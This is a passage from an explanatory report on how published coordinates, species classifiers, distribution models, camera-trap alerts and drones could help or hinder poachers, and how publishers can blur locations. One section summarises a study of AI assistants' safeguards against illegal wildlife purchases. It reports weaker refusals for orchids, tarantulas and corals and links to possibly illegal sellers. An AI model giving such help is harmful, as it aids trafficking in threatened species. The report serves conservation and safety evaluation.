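Random offsets need the same consistency. Suppose that a publisher moves every record of a wolf den by a fresh random distance and direction. Each published point is wrong, but the errors point in different directions, so they tend to cancel out when someone averages the points. If the publisher picks each point evenly from a circle of radius *R* around the den, the typical error of the average of *n* points is:

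typical error = *R* / √(2*n*)

With a radius of 5 kilometres, a single point is typically about 3.5 kilometres from the den. The average of 25 points is about 700 metres away, and the average of 100 is about 350 metres away. (These distances are root mean squares, a kind of average that gives more weight to large errors.) The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, but the area to search is proportional to the square of the error, so 100 records cut that area to a hundredth of what it is with one record.

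All of this requires only arithmetic, not AI. But AI could make it easier to recognise that two pictures came from the same place, so removing the site's name or number from the records is not a reliable defence.

Publishers can prevent this by drawing one random offset for each site and reusing it. A hundred records of the den would then show the same wrong point, so averaging them would not bring anyone closer to the true location. The offset also has to stay the same when the publisher releases a new version of the data. If a project redrew its offsets within a 1-kilometre radius for each of ten annual releases, anyone who had saved all ten could average them and reduce the typical error from about 700 metres to about 220.

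Different sites need different offsets. If a project moved every point by the same distance in the same direction, one exact location on an old museum label would reveal the rest. The publisher also has to decide what counts as one site. Two volunteers may photograph the same orchid and record coordinates 10 metres apart, and software that treats these as separate sites will give the orchid two offsets.

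Generalisation to a grid avoids most of this problem. A plant stays in the same cell however many times people report it. Averaging iNaturalist's random points also reveals little, because the average approaches the centre of a fixed cell, which anyone can already work out. A little information still leaks at the cell edges. If sightings of an animal keep falling in two neighbouring cells, its den may be near the line between them.

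The average of a roaming animal's positions shows only the middle of the area it uses, so the danger is greatest for nests, dens, roosts and plants.

### A formal guarantee for locations

A fixed offset stops the averaging, but it doesn't put a number on the protection. Geo-indistinguishability does. Computer scientists introduced it in 2013 for services that use people's locations, and Imanda and Wright (2019), in *Location Privacy in Conservation*, proposed using it for wildlife. It guarantees that a published point could almost as easily have come from one place as from another place nearby. For any two places A and B that are a distance *d* apart, the publisher's method must satisfy:

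P(published point, if the animal is at A) ≤ e^(ε*d*) × P(the same point, if it is at B)

The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more protection. If ε is 0.001 per metre, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.1 for places 100 metres apart and 2.7 for places 1 kilometre apart. Suppose a collector thinks a gecko is equally likely to be in either of two caves 1 kilometre apart. The published point can raise his confidence in one of them to at most 73 percent. If the caves are 5 kilometres apart, the factor can be as high as 148, and the point could make him more than 99 percent sure.

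An ordinary random offset gives no such guarantee because it has a maximum distance. If one of the caves is just outside the circle, the collector can rule it out with certainty. The usual way to achieve geo-indistinguishability is to draw the offset from a distribution with no maximum, in which short moves are common and long ones become steadily rarer. The average move is 2/ε, or 2 kilometres in this example.

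Imanda and Wright tried the method on a dive site where people had seen hawksbill turtles and on a beach where the turtles nest. In 512 runs with ε at 0.001, the point moved an average of 1,935 metres, close to the theoretical 2 kilometres. With ε at 0.01, it moved an average of 197 metres. The distance has no upper limit, and with ε at 0.001 about 4 percent of points would move more than 5 kilometres. A scientist using the moved points to study which beaches turtles prefer could see some nests plotted well out to sea.

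Adding random noise to a turtle nest's location can move the published point into water or a town. This weakens privacy because nesting beaches are narrow, and a searcher can rule out any part of the map that is not beach. The publisher could redraw the point until it lands on sand, but Imanda and Wright warn that an attacker might exploit the redrawing. They also leave open how much noise a turtle study could tolerate before its conclusions changed, and whether someone could work out the true locations from several published points close together.

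Repetition weakens this guarantee as well. If a publisher releases ten fresh points for the same cave, each with ε at 0.001, the factors multiply, and the limit for two caves 1 kilometre apart rises from 2.7 to about 22,000, which is no protection in practice. The publisher again has to draw one point and reuse it.

The guarantee limits only what the published point reveals, so it can't hide a gecko from someone who already knows that the district has only one suitable cave, or who has a photograph of the entrance. The coarse grid that Chapman recommends seems better for most wildlife databases and is easier to explain. The formal method is more useful when a publisher needs to release many separate sites and can say how far apart the plausible alternatives are.

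### What distribution models reveal

A species distribution model can suggest where a species may live, even in places where nobody has published a record of it. *OCELOT* (van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a very large one from Google, trained on about 2 billion GBIF records of 100,000 taxa, or named kinds of organism. Earlier neural networks for this task used about a hundredth as many records. The model takes a location's coordinates and a numerical summary of satellite imagery. This summary is available for every 10-metre square and reflects features such as vegetation, terrain and human land use.

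To test the model in areas where it had no records, the researchers removed all the records from blocks of land up to 600 kilometres across and had it rank places there for each species. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, a version that used only coordinates scored 0.076. Adding the satellite data raised the score by 51 percent, to 0.115, which is still low. The score somewhat understates the model's accuracy, because a place where a species lives but hasn't been recorded counts as a wrong answer. Even so, a collector who followed the model's suggestions into an unsurveyed region would often fail to find the species.

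OCELOT's output is also easy to misread. The model predicts relative occurrence, which is the share of records at a place that would belong to a given species. Suppose a gecko is equally common on two hillsides, and each produces two records of it. If the first hillside also produces ten records of other species and the second produces a thousand, the gecko's relative occurrence is 17 percent on the first and 0.2 percent on the second. The model doesn't account for seasons or migration, so it can't show where an animal is today.

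That makes it a poor tool for hunting a tiger, but it could help a plant collector find the right habitat within a coarse grid cell.

van Merriënboer and colleagues acknowledge the danger to endangered species. Their ethics statement relies on GBIF's generalised locations for sensitive species and says that OCELOT "inherits these protections". This is partly right. A model that has seen only a plant's blurred locations can't simply repeat the exact ones, and the blurring also makes it harder to learn which habitat the plant prefers. But where a supplier has failed to blur a sensitive species, the model learns from the exact location.

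The model also combines what it has learned about a species with what it has learned about its genus and family, which helps when the species has few records of its own. Exact locations for common orchids might therefore sharpen the habitat prediction for a rare orchid whose locations are blurred. The measured benefit was small, however, raising the score for rare species only from 0.072 to 0.075.

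The model may not include the species that collectors could harm most quickly. It covers the 100,000 taxa with the most records, and the least recorded of these has 132. A well-known orchid or tortoise with hundreds of blurred records could be included, but a newly described gecko that a few biologists have seen in one cave would not be.

The researchers plan to release the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. After that, nobody could withdraw a prediction that turned out to be too revealing. Before the release, organisations that hold exact records of sensitive species could compare the model's predictions with the true sites and measure how much of each blurred cell a collector could skip. If a collector could skip most of the cell for some species, Google could leave those species out of the public version or release only coarse predictions for them.

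## Does automatic species recognition help poachers?

A species classifier identifies the species in a picture but not the location, so it is most useful to someone who knows where their pictures were taken but not which species they show. It can also save time for someone who could recognise the species but has too many pictures to look through.

### What open classifiers can do

BioCLIP 2 learned from 214 million pictures, each paired with the organism's scientific classification from kingdom down to species where that was known. Training gave each picture and its matching text similar numerical descriptions. To identify a new picture, the software compares it with a list of candidate names and picks the closest. The user supplies the list, and identifying a plant from 25 candidates is much easier than from several hundred.

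*BioCLIP 2* reports how often the model picked the right name without first seeing example pictures for the task. SigLIP is a general-purpose image model.

| Test | Random guessing | SigLIP | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 4.0% | 81.8% | 96.8% |
| Fungi | 4.0% | 36.9% | 83.8% |
| Rare species | 0.3% | 47.6% | 76.8% |
| Camera-trap pictures | 3.5% | 33.7% | 53.9% |
| Insects (the harder of two sets) | 1.0% | 20.7% | 27.7% |

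The difference between the last two columns roughly measures how much BioCLIP 2 improved on the tools people already had. For rare species, it was about 29 percentage points. General-purpose models have improved since SigLIP, so the advantage may now be smaller.

The training pictures cover 36,370 threatened species, or 77 percent of those on the Red List, though some species have far more pictures than others. Members of the public took most of the pictures, and only about 618,000 of those from GBIF came from camera traps. That may be one reason the model does worse on camera-trap pictures, where the animal is often dark, blurred or half out of the frame.

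SpeciesNet was built for camera traps and has more than 2,000 labels. It rules out species that don't live in the country where the picture was taken, and gives a genus, family or broader group when its confidence in the species is low. Fergus tested it on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. It named the right species in 53 percent of them, compared with 90 percent for DeepFaune-SSA, a regional model that covers only 33 kinds of African animal. SpeciesNet's score was low mostly because it gave a species name for only 57 percent of the pictures. Roughly nine in ten of those names must have been right.

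BirdNET, from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and Chemnitz University of Technology, identifies birds by sound. It converts each three-second stretch of a recording into an image of its frequencies and gives every species on its list a score. Its accuracy depends heavily on background noise, the bird's distance from the microphone and the minimum score the user counts as a detection.

### Are exact locations the main danger?

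*BioCLIP 2* argues that exact locations endanger threatened species more than better classification does. Its only citation for this is Lindenmayer and Scheele's 2017 essay against publishing locations. The essay supports the claim that locations are dangerous, but it doesn't compare that danger with the danger from classifiers, and it is older than all the models in the table.

The dataset has no geotags, so nobody can read locations from it. But many of its pictures came from GBIF, where a collector can look up a species by name and see any coordinates the supplier has published. The dataset is therefore no more dangerous than GBIF as a source of locations.

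The comparison also treats classification and location as separate dangers, but a poacher needs to know both what species is present and where it is. A classifier can supply the species name when a record has only an exact location, but it adds nothing to a record that has the name and lacks the location.

### Searching pictures that nobody has named

A hiker might post a geotagged photograph of an orchid without knowing its species. A collector would not find the post by searching for the orchid's name, but could find it by running a classifier on posted photographs.

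In *Balancing Accessibility and Security*, Fox, Di Minin and colleagues describe how researchers turn such posts into data. Open-source software collects pictures with locations attached, a classifier names the species, and the results become a map of where endangered species live. They warn that this gives poachers the same access as researchers, and that faster processing could help poachers act while a sighting is still recent.

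The number of useful records from such a search is roughly:

records = pictures × share with an exact location × share showing the species × share the classifier recognises

Suppose a search covers 100 million pictures, 5 percent of them have an exact location, and one in 100,000 of those shows the orchid. That makes 50 pictures of the orchid, and a classifier that recognised 77 percent of them would find about 38. If it also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other pictures with locations, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms. A person who spent five seconds on each flagged picture would finish in about seven hours. At that rate, looking through all 5 million pictures with locations would take more than 6,900 hours.

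Only the 77 percent figure comes from a real test, and that test had a few hundred candidate species. Accuracy would probably be lower in a search through everything people photograph. But even a much less accurate classifier would make it practical to run a search that nobody would attempt by hand, so the claim in *BioCLIP 2* is weakest on this point.

The searcher would still need bulk access to the pictures, with exact locations attached. Many social networks limit automatic collection and strip GPS data from picture files. Without that data, the searcher would have to estimate locations from the images themselves, which works poorly on wild scenes. The target would also have to stay where it was photographed, as a plant does.

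Fox and colleagues give no example of a poacher who searched this way. The couple in the South African succulent case come closest, since they used photographs from a citizen-science platform, but no report of the case mentions a classifier.

Unidentified pictures are also a problem for platforms that hide the locations of sensitive species, because a platform can't check a picture against its list of those species until someone has identified it. The platform could run a classifier on each new picture and hide the location if any of the likely matches is a sensitive species. Volunteers could then confirm or correct the identification. For research datasets, Fox and colleagues recommend a similar process in which AI flags possibly sensitive records and experts review them before release.

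They also advise researchers who build collection tools to gather only the data they need. Instagram's rules forbid users to coordinate poaching or sell endangered species, but a collector who only reads public posts does neither. The people who build the tools and publish the resulting maps can therefore do more to limit this danger than the rules can.

### Reading a live alert feed

A poacher who broke into a camera-trap alert feed could recognise a rhinoceros without a classifier, but the classifier would save him from having to sort the images. Trap Tracker RT, the alert software described earlier, sends alerts only for species on a group's watch-list.

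A more accurate classifier makes the alerts more useful to rangers and to anyone who steals them. If a system used SpeciesNet and its watch-list contained only "white rhinoceros", it could miss pictures that SpeciesNet had labelled with a broader group. A regional model such as DeepFaune-SSA would miss fewer animals, so a stolen feed would be more complete.

The thief would also need to know where each camera was, reach it before the animal had gone far and avoid the patrols. After an hour, a rhino walking at 2 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 12.6 square kilometres. One alert would therefore be of limited use unless he was already nearby, but several weeks of alerts from the same waterhole could show him when to wait there.

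Trap Tracker RT can also send alerts for people and vehicles. Fergus cites a survey in which more than 90 percent of researchers said their camera traps had photographed people, usually by accident. In a protected area, some of those people will be rangers, so a stolen photo archive could reveal the habits of patrols as well as those of animals.

The best evidence on how secure such systems are comes from a simulation in Steyn's (2022) master's thesis at Stellenbosch University. Steyn modelled a hypothetical network of anti-poaching devices linked to a control room and attacked it from a computer on the same network. According to the university, the routers and switches were the most vulnerable parts. Some attacks blocked a service and others intercepted data crossing the network. Steyn found that new equipment often comes with security features switched off, and countered the attacks by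 changing the settings. She told ITWeb that the systems storing the data were ultimately at most risk.

The simulation shows that a thief who got into a badly configured network could do more than read data. Blocking the alerts would also help a poacher, because rangers would not learn that someone had walked past a camera. The attacking computer was already on the network, so the simulation doesn't show how easily an outsider could get onto the network.

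News24 (2023) covered the research under a headline saying that syndicates "probably haven't yet" hacked anti-poaching technology. In the closest known example, the Javan rhino case, the gang's leader obtained archived records rather than a live feed, and no account of how he got them involves hacking.

### Does local hosting make a leak less likely?

Groups that use Trap Tracker RT keep the pictures they take, whereas Conservation AI, the closed platform from Fergus's group, gathered every partner's pictures at one institution. Five organisations in the United Kingdom and Kenya use Trap Tracker RT, some to prevent conflict between people and elephants.

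Running the model locally does not guarantee that the pictures stay local. Fergus stresses that this depends on how pictures arrive and how alerts leave. If a group uploads pictures directly to its own computer but sends alerts containing them through a commercial email service, each rhino picture still ends up on someone else's server.

The group also takes over the security work that a central host would otherwise do. Trap Tracker RT's web interface has no login, and the computer stores the passwords for any mailboxes it uses. Fergus therefore made the interface reachable only from the computer itself, and the software is not meant to be opened to a network. This works while the computer is in a locked office, but a manager who wanted to check the cameras from home might change the setting. Anyone who stole an unencrypted laptop would have the entire archive.

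A breach of a central service can expose every organisation that uses it, whereas local hosting spreads the risk among many computers. As a made-up example, suppose 50 organisations share a service with a 1 percent chance each year of a breach that exposes all of them. On average, 0.5 organisations a year would have their data exposed. If each ran its own computer with an independent 5 percent chance of a breach, the average would rise to 2.5, and the chance of at least one breach a year would be 92 percent. Under these assumptions, local hosting reduces the average loss only if each computer is less likely to be breached than the central service. But it makes a breach of all 50 at once almost impossible, even if each computer is somewhat less secure.

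Local hosting does little to stop insiders from leaking data. Staff who receive the alerts can pass them on no matter where the model runs, and they may find a local archive easier to copy than one on a foreign server.

Processing pictures on or next to the camera leaves less data to steal. Fergus describes a system in Gabon that sent only the species label by satellite, with a median delay of 7.35 minutes. Someone who intercepted a label without a location would still need to know where the camera was. Such systems need special hardware, and the models small enough to run on it recognise fewer species.

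### Helping a novice recognise a valuable species

A collector who can't tell a rare succulent from a common one may waste a trip or collect worthless plants. BioCLIP 2's results suggest that a classifier could often help him, though its 97 percent accuracy on plants comes from a test with only about 25 candidates. Its 77 percent accuracy on rare species is probably a better estimate of how well it would work for him. At that rate, nearly a quarter of the identifications would be wrong, and a collector who trusted them might dig up other species too.

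Poachers already have other ways to identify plants. In South Africa, the people who hired cycad diggers told them which plants to take. The travelling succulent collectors identified plants without a classifier, though one would have reduced the reading they had to do.

A classifier also doesn't help much with finding the plant. The Mexican "living rock" cactus looks like the stones around it, and a collector has to notice it before he can photograph it. A newly described gecko may not be on the classifier's list of candidate names.

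Recognition could matter more to someone who lives near a valuable species without realizing it. A farmer could photograph a small succulent behind his house and learn that it is a species collectors want. He already knows where it grows, so the name would be the new information.

He would still have to learn the price and find a buyer. That has happened without AI, as when foreign dealers hired villagers to collect the Laotian newt. None of the documented cases described earlier involved anyone who started poaching because an app had identified a species. Any such cases would be hard to detect, because identifying a plant with a phone is ordinary.

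### What AI assistants tell buyers

General-purpose AI assistants can answer questions about buying wildlife as well as identifying it. David Roberts and Jason Nurse of the University of Kent tested these assistants to see whether they blocked harmful requests about threatened species and how users might get round the safeguards. *AI platforms offer promise in limiting the illegal wildlife trade* (Miller, 2026) summarises their paper, which was published in *Conservation Biology*.

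The assistants did better overall than an ordinary Google search at preventing potentially illegal purchases. Gemini scored highest, closely followed by DeepSeek, Grok and ChatGPT. Some assistants gave would-be buyers information about the law, which a page of search results may not do. But the researchers also found links to websites that might be selling wildlife illegally.

The safeguards were strongest for well-known animals such as tigers, chimpanzees and slow lorises, and weakest for corals, tarantulas and orchids. Roberts suggested that the difference reflects how much attention society and politicians give each species, because the assistants learn from online text.

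This pattern is worrying because orchids and tarantulas are small and easy to carry, collectors will pay for unusual ones, and better protection for tigers doesn't help them. Miller reports a ranking but no failure rates, so the size of the differences is unclear. The test concerned buyers rather than people looking for wild plants, so it doesn't show whether an assistant would help someone find a living population, though more buyers could still encourage more poaching.

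Developers could fix part of this by testing their assistants on all species covered by CITES, the treaty that regulates international trade in threatened wildlife, rather than on a few famous animals. The aim would be for assistants to refuse to help with an illegal purchase but still answer a grower who asks whether an orchid came from a legal nursery.

### Finding illegal goods in online listings

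Classifiers also help investigators find poached wildlife after it goes on sale. A team led by Juliana Freire has collected more than 11 million online advertisements for wildlife products, according to NYU Tandon's *How AI Is Tracking Illegal Wildlife Trade Hidden in Online Marketplaces*. Nobody could check that many by hand. Searching for a species' name misses many listings, because sellers leave out the name, replace it with an emoji or post only a photograph (Fortune, 2026).

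*Detection of trade in products derived from threatened species using machine learning* (Kulkarni, Wu and Di Minin, 2025) describes a model trained to recognise elephant, pangolin and tiger products in images. The International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) supplied 39,941 pictures, many showing wood, plastic or marble objects that looked like real animal products. The model draws a box around each suspicious item and labels it with the animal it came from.

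A single model trained on pictures of elephant, pangolin and tiger products was right in 84 percent of cases overall, with 71 percent for elephant products and between 90 and 94 percent for pangolin and tiger products. It worked better than separate models for each animal. The separate pangolin model was right only about 71 percent of the time, probably because it had far fewer pictures to learn from. Kulkarni and colleagues also built a phone app for inspectors, which was right on 91 percent of a further 138 pictures, though with so few pictures its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 95 percent.

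Even a fairly accurate model produces many false alarms when illegal goods are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 listings show ivory. The model would find about 710 of them. It was right on 82 percent of the pictures without wildlife products, so if all its mistakes on those were false alarms, it would also flag about 17,700 listings without ivory. Only 4 percent of the flagged listings would contain ivory. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the test was full of lookalikes and most real listings are not. Even at that rate, investigators would have to check only about a fifth of the listings. *A new AI tool could help fight online wildlife trafficking* (Ionescu, 2026) likewise describes the tool's purpose as choosing which items deserve a closer look.

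A picture rarely shows whether a sale is illegal. IFAW's collection contained 5,409 pictures categorized as ambiguous mammoth ivory, which is legal to sell in many countries, and 414 of antique ivory. A seller may also have a permit. *Descriptive Analysis of Online Wildlife Products Using Vision Language Models* proposes a system that adds each species' Red List and CITES status to a description of the product. This helps investigators know which rules apply, but someone still has to check the documents. *From Forest Extraction to Digital Markets*, on the macaw trade, also calls for experts to confirm what automatic screening finds.

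IFAW already uses such a model with the Chinese technology company Baidu. Their 2024 version covers 34 species and detects illegal products with 86 percent average accuracy, according to IFAW's *Disrupting Wildlife Cybercrime* (2024). IFAW reports that the project has helped screen more than 500,000 pictures and remove over 18,000 posts since 2020. Technology companies together blocked or removed more than 23 million listings and accounts between 2018 and 2023, according to Fortune, though that total doesn't separate AI's work from people's.

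Removals are also a poor measure of how much trade has stopped, because a seller can post the same item again. The Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online's *How AI is helping keep endangered species offline and in the wild* (2025) explains that many companies weren't counting wildlife removals in 2018, so better record-keeping may have raised the totals too. Even so, classifiers used this way are documented to have found illegal goods, while the help they might give poachers is still hypothetical.

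### What can developers still control after release?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer, and the developer can't monitor its use or take it back. The table shows which safeguards still work after the weights are published.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Does it work once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing coordinates and site names before training | The model learning to link pictures to exact places | Yes, for whatever was removed |
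| Leaving out pictures from the most sensitive sites | The model learning those sites' backgrounds | Yes |
| Leaving out sensitive species | The model naming them | Only partly, because users can add them |
| Refusing or giving vaguer answers | A user identifying a sensitive species | No, unless the user relies on the developer's service |
| Testing for location leakage | The release of a revealing model | Only if the test comes before release |
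| Securing alerts and archives | The theft of sightings | Yes |

Leaving a species out of a model protects it less than it seems to, because users can teach the model new species with a few pictures. With five example pictures of each rare species, BioCLIP 2 identified 77.2 percent of the test pictures, almost the same as when it was given only the names. This result may overstate how well it would learn a species missing from its training data, which probably included other pictures of many of these species. The omission would also hurt customs officers and rangers, who need to recognise the species that poachers want.

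A developer who runs a classifier as an online service could show the public only the genus of a sensitive cactus and give approved inspectors the species, much like tiered access to coordinates. But this achieves little if a comparable model is already free to download. Licences also offer limited protection. DeepFaune-SSA's licence forbids commercial use, which may deter a company but is unlikely to deter someone already smuggling plants.

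Even without coordinates, a model could retain some information about particular sites. Fergus cites research by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, who found that camera-trap classifiers identify animals poorly at new sites and may rely on the backgrounds in their training images. Models can also learn ecological facts that nobody labelled. For example, as BioCLIP 2's training data grew, its numerical descriptions of freshwater and saltwater fish moved further apart.

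Developers could also compare classifiers' output with true sites, as suggested earlier for OCELOT, Google's species distribution model. If a classifier substantially narrowed the search for those sites, the developer could remove the pictures responsible and retrain it before release. Passing this test would be stronger evidence of safety than the absence of geotags.

Securing the alerts protects the most recent and exact information, and it works even if the models are public. A group can require a login, encrypt the uploads and the computer's disk, delete old alerts and keep the list of recipients short. It can also send only the species and a camera code, without the picture or place name. A ranger could then find the location on the camera map, which someone who had stolen only the message wouldn't have.

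## What do drones and thermal cameras change?

Passwords and blurred coordinates protect records, but they can't stop someone from flying a drone over a hillside to look for animals. A drone also shows where an animal is now, so the user doesn't have to guess how far it has moved since the last recorded sighting. The user still has to choose the right hillside, and the camera has to detect the animal.

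### How a thermal camera finds an animal

Everything emits infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces emit more of it. A thermal camera turns these differences into a picture, so an animal shows up only if its surface is warmer or cooler than the ground around it. If both surfaces emit equally well, the difference for each square metre is:

contrast = σ × (T_animal⁴ − T_ground⁴)

The temperatures are in kelvin, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose the surface of an animal's coat is at 30°C. On a cool night, with the ground at 10°C, the coat emits about 114 watts per square metre more than the ground, and the animal appears as a bright shape. When the sun has warmed the ground to 30°C, the contrast is zero, a point engineers call "thermal crossover". At 45°C the ground is brighter, and the animal appears as a dark shape. Real ground doesn't warm evenly, so a sunlit rock or a termite mound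 can look like an animal, and rocks may stay warm for hours after sunset.

Leaves block the radiation from whatever is under them. In closed forest, the camera can detect an animal only through gaps in the canopy. It can't show a gecko inside a cave at all, and a plant or a reptile in the open is often close to the temperature of its surroundings. Thermal drones therefore add most for large, warm animals in open country, and least for the small species that stay put, which are the ones that published coordinates endanger most. (An ordinary camera on a drone could still pick out some plants by their colour or shape.)

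Thermal cameras also have few pixels. *Efficient Endangered Deer Species Monitoring with UAV Aerial Imagery and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a drone whose thermal camera records 640 by 512 pixels, or about a third of a megapixel, while the ordinary cameras on the project's other drones record 20 megapixels. The width of ground that each pixel covers is:

pixel width = 2 × height × tan(field of view ÷ 2) ÷ pixels across the picture

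The table applies this to a 640-pixel camera with an assumed 30-degree field of view.

| Height | Width of ground in view | Pixels across a 40 cm hare | Pixels across a person from above (50 cm) | Pixels along a 3.5 m rhino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 27 m | 10 | 12 | 84 |
| 100 m | 54 m | 5 | 6 | 42 |
| 400 m | 214 m | 1 | 1 or 2 | 10 |

At 400 metres a rhino still has a recognisable shape, but a person appears as a dot. This hinders rangers, who are looking for people, more than poachers, who are looking for rhinos. A zoom lens puts more pixels on the target but narrows the view, so the search takes longer.

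Software can search the pictures automatically, but it needs examples to learn from. The deer researchers had both kinds of camera but left the thermal pictures out of the training because too few of them showed the deer.

### How much ground a drone can search

The area a drone covers in one flight is roughly its speed times its search time times the width of the strip it searches. *Kruger National Park uses drones and AI to map 1 million hectares* (Williams, 2026) reports that drones surveying the South African park had covered nearly 600,000 hectares since October, travelling over 60,000 kilometres in more than 800 flights. The average flight therefore covered about 7.5 square kilometres over 75 kilometres of travel, which implies a strip about 100 metres wide. In 2020, an area of that size in Kruger held about one white rhino on average.

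A small drone with a half-hour battery covers much less. At 36 kilometres an hour, with the same 100-metre strip, it would search 1.8 square kilometres. Someone walking at 3 kilometres an hour who could see 50 metres to each side would cover 0.15 square kilometres in that time. In this made-up comparison, the drone searches twelve times as fast, which is a large advantage but not enough to search a whole park.

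For that reason, hiding records can still slow a poacher with a drone. If the only public record of an animal places it in a 0.1-degree cell, which covers 123 square kilometres at the equator, searching the cell would take about 68 flights. An exact and recent record might cut that to one. But hiding the record does nothing against a poacher who already knows which valley the animals use.

The Kruger survey is a wildlife count, not an anti-poaching operation. Carnie (2026), in *Drones, cameras, action!*, puts its collection at nearly 60 million photographs, which AI models are searching for animals, trees and other features. Williams reports that the park plans to train models to count more than 50 species. Like the camera-trap archives described earlier, the photographs need protection, because repeated surveys could show where rhinos keep returning.

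### Noise

Animals can hear drones, and some react badly. The University of Oxford's *Drones can be an ally in the sky to help save elephants* describes 35 trials with 14 elephant families in northern Kenya. About half showed signs of disturbance, but when a drone flew high and steadily, the elephants changed their behaviour only briefly or not at all. In *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025), animals ran from the drone in four of seven missions. They became more watchful an average of 51 seconds before they ran (22 seconds in one mission and 91 in another). The system is designed to detect that change so the pilot can slow down or back away.

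A poacher's drone could therefore frighten off the animal it was meant to find. This is a weak defence, and it may get weaker if animals become used to researchers' and rangers' drones. Some people use the noise deliberately to move animals. The conservationist Carel Verhoef and a team of ranger pilots used a small fleet of drones to drive 150 elephants 70 kilometres at night near the Tanzania-Kenya border, according to Daily Maverick's *How South Africans are using high tech to rewrite the rules* (2026).

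### Have poachers used drones?

Courts have confirmed that poachers have used drones and thermal cameras, at least to hunt common animals. The clearest case comes from Hangzhou in eastern China. Huanqiu's *改装无人机用来非法狩猎?* ("Modified drones used for illegal hunting?", 2026) reports that a man bought a drone kit, a thermal camera and weapons for the drone to carry. In September and October 2025 he flew it over wooded hills to find animals and attack them from above, while two friends collected the kill. They took two hares and two muntjac, a kind of small deer, officially valued at 6,160 yuan (under $1,000). In April 2026 a court convicted him of illegal hunting because he had used banned methods in a closed area during a closed season. Prosecutors dropped the case against his friends as minor.

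China's Supreme People's Court publicised a similar case from Jiangxi province in June 2026. *Top court spotlights illegal hunting of wildlife using drones equipped with arrows* (Cao, 2026) reports that the hunter bought his equipment online in March 2025 and used thermal imaging to find wildlife near a village. The court called this an emerging form of crime. In both cases the drone killed or captured the animals as well as finding them, so it gave the hunters more than any leaked database could have.

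The Indiana case was different because the hunters used a drone only to scout. For weeks in 2025, residents of the small town of Madison noticed a drone following a famous 17-point buck. Two cousins killed the deer on 2 October, the second day of the season. Deer hunting was legal that day, but a 2024 state law bans using a drone to search for game from 14 days before the season until it ends. Magill (2026), in *Indiana Scores First Drone Deer Hunting Conviction in Landmark UAV Poaching Case*, reports that the flight logs showed tracking from 14 September, with up to seven flights on some days. The drone's owner pleaded guilty and received 60 days' probation, a one-year loss of his hunting licence, a $500 charge for the deer, fines and court fees. His cousin entered a programme that will lead to dismissal of the charges if he meets its conditions.

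How much the drone helped is in dispute. WFIU and WTIU's *Rural Hoosiers lean on the law to fight drones* (2026) quotes Josh Thomas, the conservation officer who investigated, as saying it was "unbelievable how much they knew" about the deer's whereabouts. The cousin replied that nobody needed a drone, because the deer often crossed the same land beside a main road and drivers stopped to look at it. He also said the drone had recorded no video of the deer on the morning of the kill. Both men have an interest in their version. The logs prove that the hunters broke the law, but they can't show whether the two would have found the deer without the drone. Since many locals knew where the deer lived, the drone may have helped only a little.

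| Use of drones | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hares and muntjac, Hangzhou, 2025 | Confirmed | Conviction in 2026 |
| Wildlife in Jiangxi, 2025 | Confirmed | Case publicised by China's highest court |
| Famous buck, Indiana, 2025 | Confirmed | Flight logs and a guilty plea |
| Other hunts in south-eastern Indiana | Alleged | 15 tips to officers after the case became known |
| Scouting by rhino, elephant or tiger gangs | Feared | None of the confirmed cases involves these animals |

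Thomas said drone-aided hunting is hard to detect and hard to prove, so the number of convictions is probably a poor guide to how common it is. An earlier Indiana case involving waterfowl did not lead to a conviction. The buck case was unusual because the animal was so famous that neighbours saw the drone being used to watch it. Far fewer people would see a drone over an empty hillside at night.

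Once officers have a suspect, though, a drone can provide better evidence than most of the methods in the earlier cases. In Indiana, officers seized the drone and its controller, and a laboratory extracted a record of everywhere the drone had flown.

### What hunting laws suggest about the advantage

Lawful hunters also have to find animals, so the limits on their equipment suggest how much regulators think it helps. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 939* (2026) has been in force since 1 July 2026. From 30 August to 31 December each year, it bans drones, thermal imaging and night vision for hunting or scouting big game and game birds. It also bans trail cameras that transmit their pictures, but only on public land.

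The trail-camera rule separates recent information from old information. Idaho Fish and Game's *Here's how IDFG proposals could affect hunting technology rules* explains that the agency was not proposing to ban all trail cameras, although some hunters believed it was. A hunter can still leave out a camera that stores pictures on a card. It photographs the same elk that a transmitting camera would, but the hunter doesn't see the pictures until he collects the card.

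Other rules restrict when hunters can scout from the air. Under an older part of Idaho's law, nobody may find big game from an aircraft, including a drone, in order to hunt it on the same calendar day. Indiana's ban starts two weeks before the season. Both rules imply that a sighting becomes less useful with time, but Indiana's implies that it stays useful for longer.

Legislators did not base these limits on a measurement of how many more animals hunters kill with drones. The head of the Idaho Wildlife Federation said in MeatEater's *Idaho Restricts Technological Hunting Aids, Increases Lifetime Hunting Residency Requirement* that better technology brings more success, and that without limits the state would have to cut hunting opportunities. Fairness was another reason for the limits. The law exempts people hunting wolves, mountain lions and other predators, so it clearly was not meant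 to protect every animal. The Spokesman-Review reports that legislators had rejected nearly identical rules from the state's wildlife commission, partly because they feared hunters would kill fewer predators, and then wrote their own version.

States also disagree about using drones to recover deer that hunters have shot. Indiana and Idaho allow it, but Michigan doesn't. The company Drone Deer Recovery challenged Michigan's ban in court, along with its owner, Mike Yoder, and a hunter. The company's pilots look for a wounded deer and watch it. If the deer is dead, or the pilot thinks it will be by morning, the pilot sends the hunter a map pin.

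*Brief in Opposition* (Sherman, Gambill and Aloe, 2026), Michigan's defence of the law, says the state extended its ban on hunting from aircraft to drones in 2015 to stop hunters from gaining an "unfair advantage" and other people from disrupting hunts. State law defines taking an animal to include following or pursuing it, so a drone pilot who follows a wounded deer breaks the law even if he never sends anyone its location.

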